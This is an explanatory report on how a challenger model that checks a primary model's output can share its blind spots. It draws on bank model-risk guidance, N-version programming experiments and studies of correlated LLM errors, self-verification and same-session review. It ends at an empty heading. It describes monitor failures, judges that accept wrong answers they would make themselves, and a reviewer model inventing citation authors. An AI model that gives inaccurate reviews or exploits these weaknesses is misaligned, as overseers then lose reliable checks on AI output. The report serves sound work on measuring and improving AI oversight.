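# Detecting whether a challenger model shares the primary model's blind spots

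## Primary model, challenger and the errors that pass both

Organisations that use AI models for serious work often have a second model check the first. The primary model produces the output, such as a block of code, a credit assessment or a summary of a contract. The challenger examines each output and either flags it as wrong or passes it. Flagged outputs go back for revision or on to a person, while passed outputs go forward. Research papers call the second model a critic, a verifier or a judge. This arrangement catches errors and costs far less than having people check everything. Its weakness is that when the challenger misses an error the primary has made, nothing in the normal process brings that error to anyone's attention.

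*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes such a pair, built for commercial insurance. The primary reads a business's application, inspection reports and financial statements, and recommends that the insurer accept, decline or refer the risk. The challenger receives the draft recommendation and the reasoning behind it. Its instructions are to act as a sceptical internal reviewer, compare every stated fact with the application and look for breaches of the underwriting rules. The primary then revises once, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. Both roles ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

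The test used 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had already agreed the right decision. The primary model alone matched their decisions in 92% of cases, and the primary and challenger together matched them in 96%. In one case, a restaurant had declared that it sold no liquor, but its menu offered cocktails. The primary missed the contradiction and the challenger detected it. Another business had a daycare on its premises, which should have triggered a special underwriting rule, but neither model fully recognised this. Missed risks and conditions of that kind remained in about 2% of cases. Roy and Singh could count them only because they had the underwriters' answers for comparison.

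### Where the word "challenger" comes from

The word comes from banking, which uses it for two rather different things.

Challenge can mean criticism. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the term and defines it in much the same way. The experts who challenge a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. SR 26-2 also tells banks to consider the aggregate risk of their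 models, since models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods can go wrong at the same time, a problem close to the subject of this report.

But SR 26-2 does not cover a language model that reviews another language model, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. (The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.) The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for generative and agentic systems to its examiners in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (the administration's term for AI), the framework adds no new requirements, but in it the OCC cautions that a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject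 what a system produces, and that clicking an approval button may not amount to oversight.

In the other banking use, a challenger competes with the strategy in use. The FDIC's *Glossary*, from a 2007 manual for examiners of credit card lending, defines champion/challenger strategies as a way of testing alternatives (the challengers) against the current strategy (the champion). On its *Adaptive Control* page, the credit-scoring company FICO describes sending a small percentage of live transactions through each challenger and the majority through the champion. A challenger that gets better results can become the new champion. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) extends this to language models, proposing that a bank run and monitor a fallback model alongside its primary so that it can switch when the primary fails.

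A lender runs a competing challenger on the same task as its champion model and compares the results. This report is about criticising challengers, which judge the primary model's output. Shared weaknesses do more harm in a criticising challenger, because it passes the primary's bad outputs and the organisation then trusts them more than it did when nobody was checking. A competing challenger with the champion's weaknesses fails to beat it on those cases, which leaves the lender no worse off than before.

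Breeden also discusses this second role, which he calls LLM oversight. He grants that a model acting as judge may share the biases of the system it monitors, but thinks this mostly comes from asking it a bad question. In his view, asking whether a message is "ethical" is too vague, and a bank should instead have the judge compare the message with a list of specific assertions. An experiment described below found that better questions help a great deal, but it did not show that they remove the problem.

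### Four outcomes

An output is either right or wrong, and the challenger either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented example in which a primary model and its challenger handle 1,000 outputs.

| | Challenger flags | Challenger passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output wrong | 70 (caught errors) | 30 (escaped errors) | 100 |
| Output right | 70 (false alarms) | 830 (correctly passed) | 900 |
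| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The error rate, q, is the share of all outputs that are wrong: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The miss rate, β, is the share of wrong outputs that the challenger passes: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the challenger flags: 70 of 900, or about 8%.
- Escaped errors are outputs that are wrong and passed. As a share of all outputs they come to q × β, here 10% × 30% = 3%.

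The letters q and β follow Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026). Their paper, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studies systems in which a stronger model checks a cheap model's answers. It adds a second term for the errors that reach the user, because the replacement for a flagged output can also be wrong. In Roy and Singh's test, revisions resolved 91% of the flagged issues, so about one in eleven remained even though the challenger had caught it. The 3% in the example is therefore a minimum for the errors that users receive.

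Published figures need careful reading because papers use the same terms and symbols for different fractions. Roy and Singh report a "false positive rate" of 12% for their challenger, which they explain as about one in eight flags turning out to be a non-issue. That is a share of the flags, which can differ greatly from the false-alarm rate. In the table above, half of all flags are false alarms, but the false-alarm rate is 8%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in training, uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which counts as a miss here. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), β is the share of correct answers accepted, so a high β is good there.

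The organisation can see the bottom row of this table, 140 flags and 860 passes. If people investigate every flag, it also learns that 70 were justified and 70 were not, but it still doesn't know how many of the 860 passes were wrong. If 80 were wrong instead of 30, the primary's error rate would be 15% and the challenger's miss rate 53%, yet every number the organisation can see would be the same. To estimate either rate, someone therefore has to establish the ground truth, the correct verdict reached without relying on either model, for some of the outputs that the challenger passed. The section on random audits explains how to choose them.

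### Why the two error rates do not multiply

Multiplying the two models' error rates to estimate how many outputs are wrong and unflagged assumes that their errors are independent. If the primary and the challenger are each right 90% of the time, this gives an estimate of 1%.

The pair in the table fits that description. The primary is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and the challenger gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 (70 caught errors plus 830 correct passes). Yet 3% of outputs are errors that the challenger misses, three times the shortcut's estimate.

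The shortcut multiplies q by the challenger's failure rate over all outputs, when it should use β, the challenger's failure rate on wrong outputs. The overall rate mostly reflects performance on right outputs, which are nine times as common as wrong ones. A challenger that passed everything without reading it would also be right 90% of the time, but it would let through every wrong output, the full 10%. The 1% figure holds only if the models fail independently, meaning that the challenger is no more likely to give a wrong verdict where the primary has erred than anywhere else.

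β can also be low. When Rajput and colleagues had two strong OpenAI models check a small model's answers to hard mathematics problems, the miss rates were between 5% and 9%. However, one of those challengers flagged 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it caught errors partly by flagging too many answers.

The evidence on independence is mostly discouraging. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges count for about as much as two independent votes. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers and found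 an average overlap of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These results are encouraging for combining different judges, but they don't establish independence. If overlap means the share of all mistakes made by either verifier that both made, two unrelated verifiers that each erred on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%. Chance alone would produce figures like those in the study only if the error rate were around 30%. The study also compared judges with one another, whereas a challenger's value depends on how it performs on the primary model's errors.

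### What counts as a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the primary makes and that the challenger passes more often than an equally able, unrelated checker would. In the table, the challenger passed 30 of the primary's 100 errors. If an unrelated checker of the same ability would also have passed 30, the challenger is a weak checker but has no particular overlap with the primary. If the unrelated checker would have passed only 12, the overlap accounts for the other 18.

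Other writers define "blind spot" differently. Rajput and colleagues call β the "blind-spot rate", whatever its cause, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* uses "blind spot" for defects that one reviewer misses and another catches. The narrower sense used here is useful because a high miss rate has several possible causes, which need different fixes.

A challenger may be too weak to catch the primary model's errors. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check school mathematics answers from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. It passed 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. They attribute this to better models making subtler mistakes, which are harder for any fixed checker to catch. That seems likely, but the experiment cannot rule out that the larger models' mistakes also became more like the challenger's own. The analysis of 350 models found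 that larger, more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so both effects may have contributed.

A challenger may also pass the primary model's errors because it is too lenient. Every checker has some threshold for objecting, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers built on language models tend to favour accepting answers, although one specialised mathematics verifier was much stricter, accepting only 2% of wrong answers and rejecting 39% of correct ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows that detection also depends heavily on the prompt. In its experiment, models had to find the fault in chains of reasoning with necessary premises removed. They detected 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one built on a taxonomy of errors, both at a false-alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed specifically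 at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%.

Only that last step looks like a change in leniency, since the models caught more omissions but also raised more false alarms. The jump from 31% to 79% added no false alarms, so the models could evidently detect most of the omissions but had not been checking for them. Someone who measured the miss rate only under the generic prompt might well have concluded that the models could not detect missing premises.

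A shared blind spot is a property of the primary and challenger as a pair. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching randomly chosen errors and still miss many of those made by the generator it checks. The same challenger may therefore work well with one primary and badly with another, and a good score on someone else's test set is weak evidence of how it will do with either.

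A single escaped error, like the one in the daycare case, is weak evidence of a shared blind spot. Both roles ran on the same model, so a shared blind spot is an obvious possible explanation. But the rule was also unusual, and a capable checker from another developer might have missed it too. Distinguishing between these explanations takes many errors and a comparison checker, and a later section describes the test.

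### What an organisation has to find out

Anyone who relies on a challenger needs to know how much error passes both models, whether overlap between the models is the cause, and whether the amount of error or the overlap is changing.

The escape rate determines whether the arrangement is good enough for its purpose. A rate of 3% may be tolerable in draft marketing copy but unacceptable in decisions about which risks to insure. The right fix depends on why errors escape. If the challenger is too weak, a stronger model from the same family may fix the problem, and if it is too lenient, a better prompt may. But if the two models share a blind spot, the organisation could pay for both changes and still miss the same errors.

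Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small primary model on corrected versions of the answers its challenger had flagged. They hoped to improve the primary, but the retraining made it worse. The error in the delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round when judged by the challenger, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the true answers, so a team that relied on the challenger's figures would have missed the problem. This was a single training run, and the exact path could differ in another, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

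## Why separately built models fail on the same cases

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The technique was attractive because independent failures rarely coincide. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million.

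By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways ran pairs of signalling programs that turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. These pairs were much like a primary model and its challenger. A disagreement stopped the process, but an error that both programs made in the same way went undetected. Some engineers proposed testing software this way, counting an output as correct if two versions agreed on it.

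### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

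Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5, far above the required 2.33.

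Distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. Both failed on 325 of the same inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

Some programmers made the same mistakes, and the specification was not the source. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

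However, programs that share a mistake don't necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that contained it, yet it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs that made both fail on the same inputs. Comparing the explanations for two models' errors is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often the models fail together.

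### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students doing a class project, that the programs had too little testing, and that nobody had imposed a disciplined development process. They also thought the task was too small, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a UCLA experiment. The UCLA experiment found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

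About five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points in turn:

- **Students.** The UCLA programmers were students too. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.
- **Testing.** The students had tested their own programs before the 200-case entry test. The finished programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a better record than any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.
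- **Scale.** Both tasks were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.
- **Different results.** The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

The last answer seems decisive to me as far as the UCLA evidence goes, because

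 independence is a claim about failures, and a count of faults cannot test it. A NASA-led team, with one of the critics among its members, later ran the statistical test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises another doubt, about the task itself. The launch program contains many OR operations. An error in one condition of an OR stays hidden if any other condition is true, so it surfaces only on inputs where all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, so two versions will tend to fail together even if their internal errors are unrelated. Bishop estimates that this could multiply joint failures by ten to a hundred, which makes the launch program something of a worst case.

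The NASA programs did mostly arithmetic, so few errors could be hidden in this way. Their failures still coincided, and a majority vote among three of them still failed about a quarter as often as a single program. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson measured may therefore be specific to their task, but dependent failures also occur in other tasks.

### Hard inputs are enough to cause it

Independently written programs can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

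Imagine all the programs that people might write for a given specification, and pick one at random. Let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. Now pick a second program in the same way, without regard to the first. On any one input the two choices are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives the overall rate of joint failure. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

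P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they share nothing but the task.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and the other 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 50%. The mean failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 5.9% × 5.9% = 0.35% of them. The true figure is 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)² = 2.5%, about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs.

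The same arithmetic applies to a primary and a challenger if the challenger "fails" when it passes a wrong output. The primary errs on 5.9% of inputs and both models fail on 2.5%, so the challenger's miss rate, β, is 2.5 ÷ 5.9, or 43%. Its failure rate over all inputs is 5.9%. The miss rate is higher because an error by the primary is evidence that the input is hard, and the challenger also does badly on hard inputs.

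How much this matters depends on how widely difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Both land tails 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected if they were independent. But the effect can be large even when failures are rare. In another of their examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and most inputs never cause a failure. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail on less than one input in a billion. With varying difficulty, achieving that rate takes 17 programs.

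This sets the baseline for identifying a shared blind spot. In the example above, an equally able, unrelated checker also misses 43% of the primary's errors, so a challenger with that miss rate is performing badly but has no special overlap with the primary. Using the independent figure of 5.9% as the baseline would make shared blind spots appear almost everywhere.

The formula also describes an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some three-program combinations from the Knight and Leveson experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs, although voting among three programs cut failures at least tenfold on average. They also point out that nobody can normally measure θ(x) for new software, because it would take many separately written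 versions. That is less of an obstacle with language models, since anyone can run dozens of them on the same question.

### When the hard cases differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams must use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the formula becomes:

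P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose that models A and B each fail 50% of the time on a tenth of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, as in the earlier example, but that only some of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B.

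| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | B's miss rate on A's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2.5% | 43% |
| Half | 1.3% | 22% |
| One in ten | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| None | 0.11% | 1.8% |

Both models have the same overall failure rate in every row. The one-in-ten row represents independence, since a tenth of all inputs are hard for B anyway. To do better than independence, B has to be unusually good at the inputs that are hard for A.

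Bishop describes an experiment with nuclear reactor protection programs in which some pairs of faults were strongly negatively correlated. The two programs computed the same yes-or-no value, but a fault in one could only produce a wrong "yes" and a fault in the other only a wrong "no", so these faults never made both programs wrong on the same input.

Requiring a superficial difference between versions, such as a different programming language, is unlikely to stop them from sharing faults. In the experiments Bishop reviews, the choice of language had little effect on which faults the versions shared. Many of the shared faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, which every team had to read whatever language it used.

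### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the original specification, the same 200-case entry test and a million random inputs. Five coding agents running 23 models wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models in early 2026 but have since been overtaken.

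Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, nearly four times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio understates the dependence because most of the 115 expected joint failures involve one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and would often have overlapped with others by chance. Within each programming language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as independence predicts.

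Switching to a different agent often did not change which inputs caused failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs where programs from two different agents both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was geometrical, as it had been in 1986. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Programs failed together on 419 inputs in each language, out of 429 overall, so nearly all the overlap probably comes from this mistake. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the wording about angles was ambiguous, but the circle mistake looks more like an ordinary error in geometry.

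Some results are encouraging. The 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, and a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But these results come from a single specification, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about models in general, and one common mistake can account for most of the failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much larger study with weaker models. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt, producing about 200,000 programs. After discarding those that failed three basic tests, they compared the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number of shared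 failures is F₁ × F₂ ÷ T if their failures are independent.

On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did. On average, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 91% of five-program votes. The gain from voting was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, below the 98% of the best single model.

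The 66% figure doesn't show that the models have anything in common beyond the task, because the calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result predicts an excess of shared failures whenever difficulty varies. However, the study also found that voting achieved 27% of the possible gain when all three programs came from the same model and 44% when they came from different models. The tests were of the same kind in both cases, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the overlap probably comes from weaknesses specific to each model.

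Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when it asked the programmer for an unconventional solution. These prompts didn't say how the solution should differ, whereas the prompts that produced large gains in *Critical or Compliant?*, described earlier, told a checker which errors to look for.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same flawed idea, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignore how the values were arranged on it. Someone who compared these programs on only a few test cases could easily have concluded that their weaknesses were unrelated.

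### Agreement on wrong answers

Unlike a pass/fail code test, a multiple-choice question shows whether two models that are both wrong gave the same answer. A challenger that favours a different wrong answer may well flag the primary's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards built on general-knowledge exam questions, one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions).

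The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from Helm, where picking at random among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. This result is harder to interpret because such ratings are subjective, and an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same way.

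Random picking is a weak baseline for the exam questions too. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and models with nothing else in common will tend to pick the same tempting one. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. So the gap between 60% and 33% reflects both the particular questions and whatever the models share.

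Kim and colleagues ran a regression on the characteristics of each pair of models to separate the influences. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, the same-company effect was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, regardless of which companies made them. Choosing a challenger from another developer therefore helps modestly, and the benefit may shrink as both models improve.

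Nogueira and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, since the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But they measured whether programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues took only questions that both models had got wrong and measured whether the answers matched. Strong models could fail on the same cases less often and still give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Neither study settles what happens with the best models of late 2026, which are more capable than any in either sample.

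Two models from different developers can still behave almost like copies of each other, so choosing a challenger from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then tested how such agreement affects a model acting as judge. They took the most accurate model from each developer, treated its answers as the answer key and graded the other models against them. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. Models more accurate than the judge were underrated, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it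 had got wrong itself. Since the bias depends on both the judge and the model it grades, they recommend calibrating the error figures against ground truth for each such pair.

Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the primary gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge misses 30% of the primary's errors. If they matched only at the chance rate of 33%, it would miss 17%. A real challenger is given the primary's answer and can check the reasoning behind it, so it may do better than a judge that only compares answers.

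## What shared weights, shared training and shared context add

Models from separate developers miss many of the same errors because some cases are hard for all of them. Many organisations use pairs with closer ties. Roy and Singh's underwriting system used a single model as both primary and challenger. Other systems use two models from one developer, have a model review its work in the conversation that produced it, or train two models on each other's verdicts. These ties can raise the miss rate further, and they work in different ways, so removing one may not remove the others.

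### Models from the same family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 open models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that included sudoku, competition mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. Every question had a checkable answer, so Lu and colleagues could count how many wrong answers each judge accepted as correct.

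They compared the pairs by *verifier gain*, which measures how much the check improves on the primary alone:

verifier gain = share of passed outputs that are right − share of all outputs that are right

In the invented example with 1,000 outputs, the challenger passes 860, and 830 of those (96.5%) are right. The primary is right 90% of the time, so the gain is 6.5 percentage points. A challenger that passes everything has a gain of zero, and so does one that flags at random, because it removes right and wrong outputs in the same proportion. The gain can never exceed the primary's error rate, q. If the primary is right 99% of the time, the gain is at most one point, so the measure works best for comparing several challengers on the same primary.

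Lu and colleagues designed the verifier gain formula for systems in which the primary keeps trying until the challenger passes an answer. They tested 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per question, and pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. But the formula can overstate the improvement when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the primary is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, and the challenger passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. If the primary answers each question once, 67% of the passed answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it keeps trying until every question has a passed answer, only 56% of the final answers are right, a gain of 6 points, because most of the hard questions now end with a wrong answer instead of a flag. The formula doesn't overstate the improvement in this way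 when flagged outputs go to a person.

Gains were largest when models checked answers from other families, smaller when they checked answers from their own family, and smallest when they checked their own. More accurate models didn't gain more from self-checking. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

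One likely reason is that strong models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, the errors left when it checks the answer again are mostly ones it can't find. A model from another family may still catch some of them.

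The primary's strength probably matters too, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of belonging to the same family. A strong model that checks itself is judging a strong model's answers, while a challenger that judges other families gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak answers however good it is. Rajput and colleagues' fixed challenger missed more errors as the primary grew, so some of the increase that Lu and colleagues found would have appeared even if the challenger and primary were from different families.

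Better evidence comes from measuring how similar the two models' solutions are. Lu and colleagues did this for each pair of 12 models by comparing numerical representations of their solutions' meaning. The challenger passed more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

A repeat of the analysis instead measured the probability that each challenger assigned to the primary's text, relative to the average challenger. This compares different challengers on the same primary's answers, which should remove most of the effect of the primary's strength. The pattern held, and challengers that assigned higher probability to a primary's text passed more of its wrong answers. The challengers also differed in ability, so this is still only a correlation, but it is the expected result if familiar reasoning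 makes errors harder to catch.

Lu and colleagues count their four "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning text from its R1 model. The results therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from inherited weights and how much from later training. Later training seems to contribute, because after reasoning training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers and became better at checking other families' answers.

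Gains were also larger in mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a factual answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. A challenger trained on much the same text as the primary is likely to lack the same facts.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

Even a model that can recognise an error may leave it alone in its own text. Tsui (2026), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one version, it appeared in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own response and let the model continue. Nothing else changed, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message evidently had the necessary ability. Tsui measured the gap as follows:

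self-correction blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's response ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but 21% of the time when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The mistakes ranged from off-by-one answers on trivial questions to real errors taken from model-written mathematics solutions.

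Tsui traces the gap to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. In five common instruction datasets, the typical example had no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no retraining, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

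These results are weaker evidence about challengers than the headline figure suggests, because the planted errors are not the ones a model would make itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They therefore missed most of these errors both in their own output and in a user's message. Tsui also didn't ask the models for a review, and they would probably catch more if told to look for faults.

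Reasoning models had little or no self-correction blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own responses. With the same weights, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own response 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89% of the time with reasoning on.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced in Korean. The pieces were a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error.

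| Review | Material available to the reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New session | The work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

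A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old session. The most important comparison here is with a single review in the old session, and that difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The first version of Song's paper did claim that advantage. While reusing the records, Song discovered that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Language also complicates the rest of the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean, the new-session reviews were in English, and the scoring program matched both against Korean descriptions of the errors.

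Under every condition, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors, although the scoring program may have failed to recognise some correct findings. A new session removes the conversation history, but the reviewer has the same weights and no new information. For example, the first draft of Song's own paper went through several new-session reviews, one of which concentrated on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. The published version still credited Tsui with figures that Song later found were not in Tsui's paper. A reviewer with only the draft could not have checked them.

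### A record of earlier repairs

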